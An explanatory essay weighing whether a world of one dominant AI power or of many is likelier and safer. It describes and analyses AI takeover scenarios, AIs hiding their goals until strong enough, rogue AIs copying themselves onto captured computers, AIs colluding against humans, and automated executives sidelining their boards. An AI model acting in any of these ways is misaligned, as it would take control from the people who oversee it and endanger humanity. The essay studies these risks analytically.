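# Are multipolar AI scenarios more likely and more desirable than unipolar ones?

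## What unipolar and multipolar mean, and why the question splits in two

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about where power will lie once machines can do most of what humans do. In a unipolar outcome, a single holder of power can overrule all others on what matters most. In a multipolar outcome, two or more holders of power can each prevent the others from dominating. These independent holders of power are usually called poles, and a pole may be an AI system, a company, a state or a coalition.

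The debate is about AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost every domain. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that superintelligences acting on their own to gain power would be almost the only ones shaping the future, so it matters a good deal how many there are. Their "polarity problem" is to estimate how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists.

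### Singletons and decisive advantages

The older term for the unipolar extreme is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can block any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

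Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers far more than a tyrant or a machine. A democratic world republic would qualify. So would a moral code that rewarded its followers for favouring one another, if it spread to everyone and coordinated behaviour across the world. A singleton can also contain a great variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom's examples could all solve global coordination problems, of which an arms race is the standard example. He thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

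One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, describes this as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an actor has such an advantage depends on its opposition. A technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy. On that reading, a state that can ruin its rivals but cannot survive their retaliation has no decisive strategic advantage.

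An actor that has the advantage may not use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about superintelligence, made this point in a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He wrote that technology may give someone the option of becoming a singleton, but that this doesn't determine whether they take it. He did expect an AI indifferent to people to take it, and he illustrated the choice with made-up payoffs of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay about states, similarly finds it implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench themselves. Both claims are about motives, and a holder with other motives could decline to use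 the advantage.

### From one authority to a large population

Scenarios range from unipolar to multipolar. In the most unipolar scenario, one global authority controls one superintelligent system and keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. In the next, two national projects, say an American and a Chinese one, are each too strong for the other to shut down. Further along, a few companies have comparable systems. In the most multipolar scenario, many AI agents, human organisations and mixtures of the two deal with one another through markets, shared rules or open conflict.

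The multipolar part of this range divides again, because a handful of AIs and a huge population of them call for different analysis. A handful form an oligopoly in which each member can watch, threaten and bargain with the others, so the members can be modelled individually with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In a population of millions, no single agent matters much compared with the competitive pressure on all of them, so economics and evolutionary biology offer better tools. An argument that holds for three rival laboratories may therefore fail for a million agents, even though both cases are called "multipolar".

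### Counting systems, counting poles, and asking who is in charge

Discussions of polarity often conflate how many AI systems exist, how many independent poles they form, and whether humans or AIs hold the power.

The number of AI programs running doesn't determine whether a world is unipolar or who holds power in it. Suppose one company runs a million copies of a single model, and together they outclass everything else on Earth. That world is unipolar despite the million systems. The company's leaders hold the power if the copies do what those leaders want, but the AIs hold it if the copies share some other goal and act on it together.

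| Arrangement | AI systems | Poles | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million obedient copies and outclasses everyone | A million | One | The company's leaders |
| Two governments run projects that neither can disable | Many | Two | Humans |
| One AI escapes its makers and nobody can stop it | One, or many copies | One | The AI |
| Rival AIs outgrow human control and hold each other in check | Several | Several | AIs |
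| The same AIs make an agreement that none of them can break | Several | One | AIs, jointly |

The copies may not stay a single pole. They start with the same goals, but further training and different experiences could make their goals diverge. Humans share nearly the same brain design and still disagree about values, sometimes violently.

The last row of the table is hard to classify. Five AIs with different makers and different goals might fight to a standstill, then sign an agreement with enforcement that no member can defeat. Someone who counts sets of values would call this world multipolar, while someone who cares about polarity because of the danger of conflict would call it unipolar, since that danger has gone. Bostrom's definition supports calling it unipolar, because the agreement works as the highest decision-making agency. Yudkowsky likewise allowed for a singleton that is a "galactic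 operating system" whose master controls respond only to an 80% vote of the population.

A workable test of whether five AIs bound by an agreement are still separate poles is whether each could leave and defend itself afterwards. If enforcement of the agreement would crush any AI that left, the five together form a single pole. The difference may hardly matter to people outside the agreement, because five AIs that cooperate well enough could shut humanity out as thoroughly as one.

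Whether humans stay in charge depends largely on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what someone intends. Any claim that an AI is aligned needs to specify with whom, because aligning it with its designers is different from aligning it with humanity. For example, an AI may be perfectly aligned with the general who commands it and still be a disaster for everybody else.

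*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the speed and extent of progress, but they predict that humans will lose control of the system, and with it their future. If a state wins the race, then, the dominant power is the state under the first doctrine and its AI under the second. Under the third doctrine, "replacement", AI takes over much human work but doesn't give anyone the means to prevail over everyone else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count only AIs as poles, so their conclusions about several superintelligences do not apply to several companies or governments without further argument.

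### During development and afterwards

Polarity also changes over time. Several companies are building frontier AI at present, so development is multipolar, but the world it produces may not be. One would expect a close race if everyone believed the winner would take everything, but also if nobody could ever pull far ahead. The number of competitors today is therefore weak evidence about the long run.

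Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which popularized these ideas, has separate chapters on decisive strategic advantage and multipolar scenarios. According to a reader's 2020 summary, he described two ways a world of several superintelligences could still become a singleton. A second technological leap, after superintelligence first arrives, could give one system a decisive advantage, or the powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races and to divide up the resources of space. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* separates the periods more sharply. It describes the time when nations' relative power shifts dramatically as unstable, and predicts that it will end in a stable unipolar order, a stable multipolar one or an existential catastrophe.

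A unipolar world could also become multipolar, though this is harder to picture. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might last forever. But he also noted that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, so a unipolar world could create rivals by settling other planets.

### How one AI became the default assumption

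The expectation of a single dominant AI rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Each better system does the next round of research faster, which produces a still better system. Yudkowsky expected an extreme version of this. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes a description of it from their debate as a "fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and the result would be an AI far smarter than anything else. Participants in the debate called this event "foom".

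Faster progress should favour one winner because it turns the same lag into a larger gap in capability. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the second 26 weeks behind. If capability doubles every 26 weeks, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every week, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. In general, the ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. The ratio stays fixed if the doubling time is constant and shrinks towards one if growth slows below the exponential. It grows if the doublings speed up, which Amadori and colleagues report that proponents of the dominance doctrine expect. Training a new large model has commonly taken three to six months, and at that pace a developer with a half-year lead completes only one or two rounds before the follower reaches the same starting point.

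A lead in capability does not automatically give an AI power over others. Whether it does depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Even a short lead could be enough if the leading AI can break into its rivals' computers and corrupt their systems before they know of the danger. But a clearly weaker follower can remain a pole if it can defend itself with few resources.

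Hanson disputed the first step. In the 2008 debate he accepted that an AI's design affects how fast it improves, but he found it hard to believe that its capability could double in perhaps an hour, which would be far out of line with earlier trends. He argued that most innovation consists of many small gains made across a large community, and that these gains spread to others. He did not think one AI could take over the world even with twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness, which together would multiply it by about a million. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned, because two systems that form their own concepts of an apple are in effect thinking in different languages. Hanson replied that industries converge on shared standards, as car makers did, and that anyone who works alone, without everyone else's improvements, usually falls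 behind. He came to see locality, the question of whether progress concentrates in one project or spreads through an economy, as their greatest disagreement.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. James Miller, a guest contributor, suggested that Hanson was describing the period after the first human-level machines, while Yudkowsky was describing the period after an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if the explosion comes long after the first human-level machines.

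Hanson expected those first machines to be emulations, software copies of human brains. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain copying, so that part of his case is dated. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of the argument, which he revisited in 2018. Christiano had already stated his doubts in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book. He noted that a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project with only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

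In 2025 and 2026, as the gap between the leading developers narrowed, several writers revived the case for multipolar scenarios. They argued that returns to AI research appear to diminish, that weaker AIs could combine against a stronger one, and that the dangers of a single controlling project had received too little scrutiny. Much recent writing on the economy after AGI implicitly assumes a multipolar world. Discussing wages, capital and property rights makes sense only if many independent agents trade, since under a singleton people would own only what it let them own.

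### Likely and desirable are separate questions

Bostrom separated the two questions from the start. He judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he listed the advantages and disadvantages of one without basing his forecast on them. Someone can think either outcome more likely and prefer either one, so there are four possible positions, and each calls for a different plan.

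In 2008, Yudkowsky thought a unipolar outcome was both more likely and better. He considered the non-singleton future "obviously abhorrent", one in which rivals waste the universe's resources on seizing and defending territory. The task was then to make sure the first superintelligence was benevolent. He also said that if he turned out to be wrong about speed, he would help uploaded human minds set up a constitutional order under majority control. That is the second position, which holds that a multipolar outcome is more likely but a unipolar one is better, and its natural project is a treaty.

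Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer. Someone who shares that preference but expects a unipolar outcome has reason to try to change the odds, for instance by helping followers defend themselves sooner. Someone who both expects and prefers a multipolar outcome can concentrate on keeping the peace among the poles. Hanson was closest to this last position, though he allowed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, and he worried about the war that creating one might require.

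Beliefs about likelihood can still affect what happens. Hanson warned that a total war over technology exists as soon as any substantial group believes that it does, so careless talk of winner-take-all races might start one. Yudkowsky replied that this holds only when progress is moderately steep, so that a project can pull away by hoarding its discoveries but not by sharing them. If progress is more gradual, nobody wins outright whatever people believe. If it comes in sudden, large jumps, as he thought it would in AI, someone gets the option of taking over even if everyone has tried to share.

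## Conceptual arguments: is one powerful AI safer than many?

Suppose humans can no longer overrule AI systems, and these systems pursue their own goals, some good for people and some not. It isn't obvious whether people should hope for one such system or many. "Aligned" here means aligned with humanity as a whole.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner shares those values. If a large population survives instead, the share of aligned AIs will be close to 10%, by the law of large numbers. Humanity would then almost certainly have some AIs on its side, although the others would outnumber them about nine to one.

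Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity's chances are better with many powerful AIs than with one. A "critical mass" of aligned AIs might protect people even if most AIs are not aligned, and humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

The argument depends heavily on how large the critical mass is. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a population of 1,000 would contain about 100 aligned ones, and almost never fewer than 70 or more than 130. Humanity would almost certainly survive if 50 were enough to protect it. But if it took 200, disaster would be almost certain, and a single AI would have been the better gamble. A large population makes the proportion of aligned AIs more predictable but doesn't raise it.

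### Three survival rules for five AIs

The same problem shows up with only five AIs. Suppose each has probability p of being aligned, regardless of whether the others are. If humanity survives whenever at least one is aligned, its chance of survival is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If it needs a majority to be aligned, the chance is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. If it needs all five, the chance is p⁵.

| What humanity needs | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
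|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruling AI that is aligned | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one aligned AI out of five | 41% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| At least three out of five | 0.9% | 50% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |

If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, five AIs are about four times as likely as one to produce a good outcome when humanity needs only one aligned AI. If humanity needs two, the chance of a good outcome with five AIs is 8%, slightly worse than the 10% with a single AI. If it needs a majority, five AIs are only about a twelfth as likely as one to produce a good outcome. Under majority rule, adding AIs makes a good outcome less likely when each AI's chance of being aligned is below 50%, and more likely when it is above 50%. If humanity needs every AI to be aligned, each additional AI makes a bad outcome more likely.

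Whether one AI or many is preferable therefore depends on the survival rule, which depends mostly on the offence-defence balance. If defence is easy, one aligned AI might be able to protect people from four hostile ones. If any AI could release a pathogen that nobody can stop, all five have to be aligned. Between these extremes, the larger side usually wins a fight, so roughly a majority must be aligned. The balance may also differ between weapons. An attacker can choose its method, so strong computer security helps little if the defences against disease are poor.

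In a multipolar world, AIs could be secure against one another while people remain easy targets for all of them. Several AIs can coexist only if each can hold off the others, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence times. But an AI that can protect its servers doesn't necessarily protect the air people breathe or their food supply. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a conflict between AIs and humans to look more like a conventional war than like the cyberattacks that inspired their model.

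### When the AIs share the same flaws

The table treats the AIs as independent of one another. But developers read the same papers, train their models on much of the same text and copy what works for competitors. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an essay on how similar the first advanced AIs will be, argues that later AIs are therefore likely to be aligned if the first one is, and misaligned if it isn't. Aligning the first system would then matter a great deal even if progress were slow and no AI ever pulled ahead.

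We can model this correlation simply by assuming a 90% chance that all five AIs share the fate of the first and a 10% chance that their fates are independent. With p at 10% and one aligned AI sufficient, humanity's chance falls from 41% to 13%, barely above the 10% chance with a single AI. But correlation helps if all five AIs must be aligned. With p at 90%, it raises humanity's chance from 59% to 87%. The number of AIs matters less as the correlation approaches one, and every row of the table converges on the single-AI row.

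Experiments show that current models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and designs, which is a concern for anyone relying on variety among models.

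AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Some questions may have leaked into the models' training data, but the correlation was just as high after the researchers removed the suspect ones.

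*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of legal knowledge that parallels two of the survival rules, one requiring a single success and the other a majority. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model knew the right answer. A majority vote among 15 models got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

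These are errors on tests, and a shared mistake about Colombian law doesn't imply a shared goal. The causes may overlap, though, because the data and training methods that shape a model's factual errors also shape how it behaves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links differences in how models generate text to how strongly their failures on tests correlate. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the goals of highly capable AIs.

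Shared flaws also make failures harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when every agent makes the same mistake, a human supervisor sees them confidently agree. Having a second AI check the first then adds little, because it makes the same mistake.

AIs may vary more than this suggests. As long as nobody knows how to align an AGI, developers may try many approaches, and systems that share a learning method can still behave differently if they are trained differently. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that deliberately making the population of AIs more varied would make it harder for one AI to defeat, but might leave developers unable to align all its members with the same technique. AIs that are misaligned in the same way also won't necessarily cooperate, since two AIs that each want power for themselves have strong reason to fight.

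### War, with people as bystanders

The most direct objection to a world of many AIs is that they might fight. Even if many of them wish people well, humanity could become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty" of their conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if lasting conflict is likely enough, people may be safer taking a single gamble on one AI. Their judgement that many AIs are safer rests on their sense that lasting conflict won't be that likely.

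The risk of war at which many AIs become more dangerous than one depends on how good alignment is. If w is the chance that a war among the AIs destroys humanity, and S is humanity's chance of survival without one, then many AIs are safer than one only if S × (1 − w) is greater than p, the chance that a single AI is aligned. The rule most favourable to having many AIs is that one aligned AI out of five is enough. Under that rule, if each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, S is 41% and five AIs are safer than one until w reaches 76%. With a 90% chance of alignment, that threshold falls to 10%. The case for accepting a risk of war is therefore strongest when alignment is poor. If developers become good at alignment, a single AI is already fairly safe, and having more of them can add little safety.

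The risk of war also recurs, whereas the gamble on a single AI happens once. At a constant 1% a year, the risk of war would cancel the advantage of having many AIs in about 140 years at 10% alignment, and in a little over ten years at 90%. This would not happen if the risk fell steadily as peace became more secure.

War is destructive, so two very intelligent AIs could usually do better by agreeing on the outcome they expect from fighting, without actually fighting. The political scientist James Fearon identified two obstacles to such agreements. Each side has private information about its strength and a reason to lie about it, and neither side can trust the other to keep a promise once breaking it becomes advantageous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both obstacles would apply to AIs. For example, a weaker AI that hands over resources to avoid a war makes its rival better able to attack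 later.

This belief is awkward for them because any reason to think that AIs can't bargain is also a reason to worry about a war that could make having many AIs unsafe. One partial answer is that their model assumes a completed defence works against every attacker, so if several AIs survive, they are in a standoff where further attacks fail. Trade could also make a rival worth keeping alive. And developers might build AIs with a basic disposition to tell the truth and keep agreements, which would weaken both of Fearon's obstacles.

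### Competition that wears alignment down

The thought experiment assumes that the share of aligned AIs stays at 10%, but competition could shrink that share even without a war. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among companies and militaries will give AI agents undesirable traits. Developers keep and copy the systems that win customers or battles. A system that asks permission or spends effort on human welfare is slower or more expensive, so it leaves fewer successors. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will largely determine which AIs become influential, and that it favours selfish ones.

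The strength of this effect depends on how much growth an AI gives up by caring for people. Suppose selfish AIs reinvest everything, while aligned AIs give up a fraction s of their growth rate to look after humans. By the time the selfish group has grown by a factor of G, its size relative to the aligned group has increased by a factor of Gˢ. For a million-fold expansion, that factor is only 1.15 if s is 1%, and about four if s is 10%. Aligned AIs can therefore survive a small sacrifice for a very long time, provided that they can defend what they have. But if the winner of each contest takes everything, even a slight handicap could decide who wins.

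Philosophers have also challenged the evolutionary premise. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks's argument isn't compelling as it stands, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolutionary processes along several dimensions, including how far someone directs them from above. Boudry, in *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, prefers the analogy of domestication. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he thinks developers could similarly select AIs for helpfulness, even in a highly competitive race.

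The dog analogy is a good answer while people do the breeding, but a much weaker one if AIs design and copy their successors, which is the scenario at issue here. Customers also select for what they notice, so a system that only appears obliging may sell just as well. The dispute continues. Boudry recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that three biologists and AI scholars have since defended the evolutionary worry in a paper on "Evolvable AI". He published a commentary on it, and they published a short reply.

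In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a version of the problem in which no AI has to be selfish in the ordinary sense. While humans are still in charge, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that don't become less competitive. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and stop using human banks, which are too slow. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove in court that they do any harm. By the time people realise the companies are working towards something incompatible with human survival, everyone depends on them. Eventually industry uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

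Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax theirs. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone may lead and, if one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one AI wouldn't stop the production economy, because competitors would fill the gap. Critch wants developers to give AIs strong preferences against pushing humans aside, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

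Critch's story doesn't explain why an AI that really serves its company's shareholders wouldn't buy them air when they are running out. An aligned AI could do the same trade and still spend the proceeds on people. It could also warn the board of the danger. On this view, Critch has described ordinary misalignment spread over many companies, and aligning each AI with its owners would solve most of the problem.

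Critch answers that alignment comes in degrees and that competition lowers it. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may not help. Critch accepts that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worries about the early period, when companies that care only about acquiring more could quickly outcompete the rest.

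People still disagree about whether the owners, or AIs acting for them, can reach an agreement in time. An optimist can argue that a well-aligned AI would be good at designing such agreements, and would want one as soon as it saw the disaster coming. But nearly everyone has to join for an agreement to work, and a company gains most by staying out while the others hold back. So no board joins first, even when each would join if all the others did.

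Well-behaved systems can also produce bad results together on a much smaller scale. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three restaurant-booking AIs that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal, although every system did what its designers asked. They argue that competition favours cooperation when the same identifiable parties meet repeatedly and can punish cheating before the damage builds up. AIs that act anonymously or through intermediaries often don't meet those conditions.

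Trivedi and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that one AI would be safer. They object to comparing a well-aligned single system with a poorly understood group of systems, since a single system might also be subtly misaligned, with nothing to check it. This objection is fair, but a group whose members share a flaw would have no useful backup either.

### AIs that agree at human expense

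The opposite danger is that the AIs cooperate too well. Yudkowsky has argued that a system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people try to play them off against each other. The agents could combine their goals into one compromise goal and pursue it jointly, each getting more than it would by fighting. If none of them cares about humans, they have no reason to include human interests in the compromise.

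This objection and the war objection make opposite assumptions about bargaining between AIs. AIs that can make binding agreements are unlikely to go to war but can easily form a pact against humans. Without binding agreements, such a pact is fragile and war is the bigger concern. Anyone who gives both dangers full weight has to explain why AIs could agree to act against humanity but not to keep peace with one another. Possible explanations, such as a short alliance to seize human resources followed by a fight over the spoils, need their own arguments.

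Aligned AIs could hold out for human interests in such a negotiation, but how much they would get depends on what they could do if the talks failed. If four unaligned AIs could defeat a single aligned one with few losses, they would have no need to offer it anything. If the fight would be ruinous for them, they might prefer to leave people a planet. But if each of five AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 59% chance that none of them is, and humans would then have to bargain for themselves.

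Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison of humans with small states is less reassuring than it appears. A small state brings a coalition something its partners want, such as a port, soldiers or a vote. Humans would also have something to offer early on, because they run the power stations and chip factories that AIs depend on. Once machines can do all of that work, it's hard to see what humans could still offer. So people probably need to use their bargaining power to secure lasting protections while they still have it.

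### Second chances and containing rogue AIs

Developers can watch the first AI fail, work out why, and build a better one only if that AI can't take over. This kind of trial and error has helped with alignment before. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to write down a method for aligning GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of experimenting with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well.

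The benefit comes more from learning between attempts than from the number of attempts. Five attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 41% chance of at least one aligned AI, the same as if all five had arrived together. If each failure teaches developers enough to add ten percentage points to the next attempt's chance of success, the overall chance rises to 85%. Shared flaws help in this setting, because a fault that researchers find in one system probably exists in the others, and they can correct it everywhere.

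Having many AIs gives people second chances only if failures are visible and people survive them. If an AI hides its goals until it is strong enough to act on them, developers learn nothing from it in the meantime. Humans must also still be able to build and release new systems, and established AIs might prevent this. A single cautious project with no rivals could also provide second chances by testing one system after another before giving any of them real power, and it might have more time to do so than competitors in a race.

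A population of mostly aligned AIs could also contain a rogue minority if defence is at least as easy as attack. Human societies usually keep criminals in check because most people cooperate and no criminal can overpower everybody else. But a rogue AI can copy itself onto any computer it captures, so it may not stay in the minority for long. The containment argument for plurality is strong if 90% of AIs are aligned but poor if only 10% are, which is where the thought experiment starts.

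### Slightly wrong values

The arguments above divide AIs into aligned and misaligned, and leave out AIs whose values are almost right. Many people who worry about superintelligence think that an AI with almost the right values would be almost as bad as one with completely wrong values. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls this idea value fragility: if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises intensely will contain little that the other cares about. The standard caricature is an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

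Carlsmith considers whether having many AIs with slightly wrong values would be better than having one. He separates this from the hope that one of the many happens to have exactly the right values. If the AIs merge their goals, they act like a single agent with slightly wrong values, which is no improvement. If they divide the universe between them, one fills its portion with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, which is no better for someone who values none of these things.

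Carlsmith notices that many people still expect plurality to help, and he considers two possible reasons. Rivals might stop each AI from pushing its goals to the extreme at which small differences in values become disastrous. Or agents that constantly have to deal with one another might produce something healthier than any would alone, as an ecosystem does. He takes both ideas seriously but thinks neither is worked out well enough to rely on. Limits on power don't obviously help, because an AI can optimise just as hard within whatever options it has left. And it isn't clear why friction between AIs should push the result towards what humans value.

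Value fragility may be exaggerated. An AI that wants only paperclips has goals far from human values, but one with a slightly distorted idea of helpfulness or honesty might behave much as people would want in most circumstances. The danger also depends on how intensely the AI optimises, and Carlsmith leaves open whether even a superintelligence must pursue its goals relentlessly.

Plurality could also affect whether AIs try to take over. An AI that needs many partners to overthrow humanity has to share the gains with them, which makes the attempt less attractive. An AI might also get more of what it wants from a future run by many different people than from one built around a single person's ideals, giving it less reason to take over. These considerations matter most when a takeover would be difficult and the AI has something to lose by trying, because an easy takeover could be worth attempting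 even for a small gain.

If some of the AIs do have the right values, dividing the universe looks much better. People would then have a guaranteed tenth of everything instead of a 10% chance of having it all. Someone who thinks ten galaxies of flourishing are exactly ten times as good as one would value these options equally. For anyone who cares more about humanity surviving at all than about how many galaxies it fills, the guaranteed tenth is far better, as long as the owners of the rest leave it alone.

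## Conceptual arguments: is power safer in one set of human hands or in several?

Suppose instead that alignment works in a limited sense, so that every AI does what its operators tell it to. The danger then comes from the people giving the orders, and the question is whether one company, state or coalition should control the most capable AI, or whether several should.

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, expects the first AGIs to be obedient in this way. He argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average. He also thinks an AI that follows instructions is easier to build than one with good values of its own, partly because its operators can correct mistakes as they go.

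The survival rules for five AIs also apply to five human operators. If most operators are decent, having several is safer when a majority can restrain the rest, and more dangerous when any one of them can cause a catastrophe. But how power is divided can affect both how likely operators are to behave decently and how much damage they do if they don't. Power changes those who hold it, and a position without equals attracts people who want that kind of power.

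### What a single controller could prevent

The usual case for one controller starts with racing, because developers with competitors have a reason to skimp on safety. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think a pause would be especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival. A project with no competitors could stop there without anyone overtaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that under competition, reckless countries and companies grow faster, and careful ones then lower their standards to keep up.

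Another argument comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (working paper 2018, published 2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop crimes before they happen, there is little global governance, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use a destructive technology even at great personal cost. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

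Only some kinds of black ball call for a single controller. In the case Bostrom calls "easy nukes", anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Suppose a million people had the means, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would use it that year is 63%. Policing would have to work everywhere, because one negligent country would endanger all the others. In "safe first strike", a few powerful states each gain by attacking first, and in "worse global warming", many actors each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. A world authority could handle both, since it would have no rival to strike and could ban or tax the damaging activity. It would help less with a technology whose danger nobody foresees. It could proceed with the technology more slowly than competitors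 would, but if it misjudged the risk, nobody else could stop it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several technologies that AI could make possible, including "mirror" bacteria, against which the immune system has little defence, and insect-sized armed drones. They calculate that one drone for each person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. (Their footnote gives the volume of a 4 × 4 × 2 centimetre drone as 16 cubic centimetres, when it should be 32. With the right figure, eight billion drones only just fit.) Industrial growth could also cause "worse global warming". If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C, and no country could prevent this by limiting only its own power production.

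Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. Several states could also leave the semi-anarchic condition without merging, by signing treaties and letting inspectors in. Better defences would reduce the need for policing, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stocks of protective equipment and early detection of new pathogens. A world authority would also bring its own problems. The journalist Kelsey Piper objected that universal surveillance would not fix selective law enforcement or laws against legitimate conduct. Hanson worried that stronger global governance would create a single point of failure and weaken competition between political systems. The argument for one controller is therefore strongest for weapons that individuals can make and nobody can defend against, and much weaker for weapons that only a state can build.

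### What could go wrong under a single controller

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also advertises the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralised technology, lists four risks of multipolar outcomes: the spread of dangerous technology, repeated attempts at takeover, situations in which pursuing self-interest harms the common interest, and the loss of an American lead that might have secured Enlightenment values worldwide. It then lists seven risks of unipolar outcomes, each of which has a reasonable reply.

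| Unipolar risk | The argument for it | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| Value lock-in | Central control could make values permanent that much of humanity rejects | Rival powers could each entrench their own values |
| Institutional stagnation | Large institutions drift from their purpose and stifle progress, as research ethics boards have | An authority limited to safety could leave other fields competitive |
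| Internal corruption | Ultimate power draws ruthless people and rewards them | Fixed terms and divided command shrink the prize |
| Single point of failure | One accident could be catastrophic, and one target invites attack and extortion | If any leak is fatal, five sites are worse than one |
| Deception by AI | One organisation tests its systems less than many would | It could pay outsiders to test them, with no competitor to hurry it |
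| First-strike instability | Rivals may attack before anyone takes over | Sharing control or benefits reduces their motive |
| Historical precedent | Unipolar rule has gone with totalitarianism and genocide | Totalitarian states had rivals abroad, so they show the danger of concentration inside a country |

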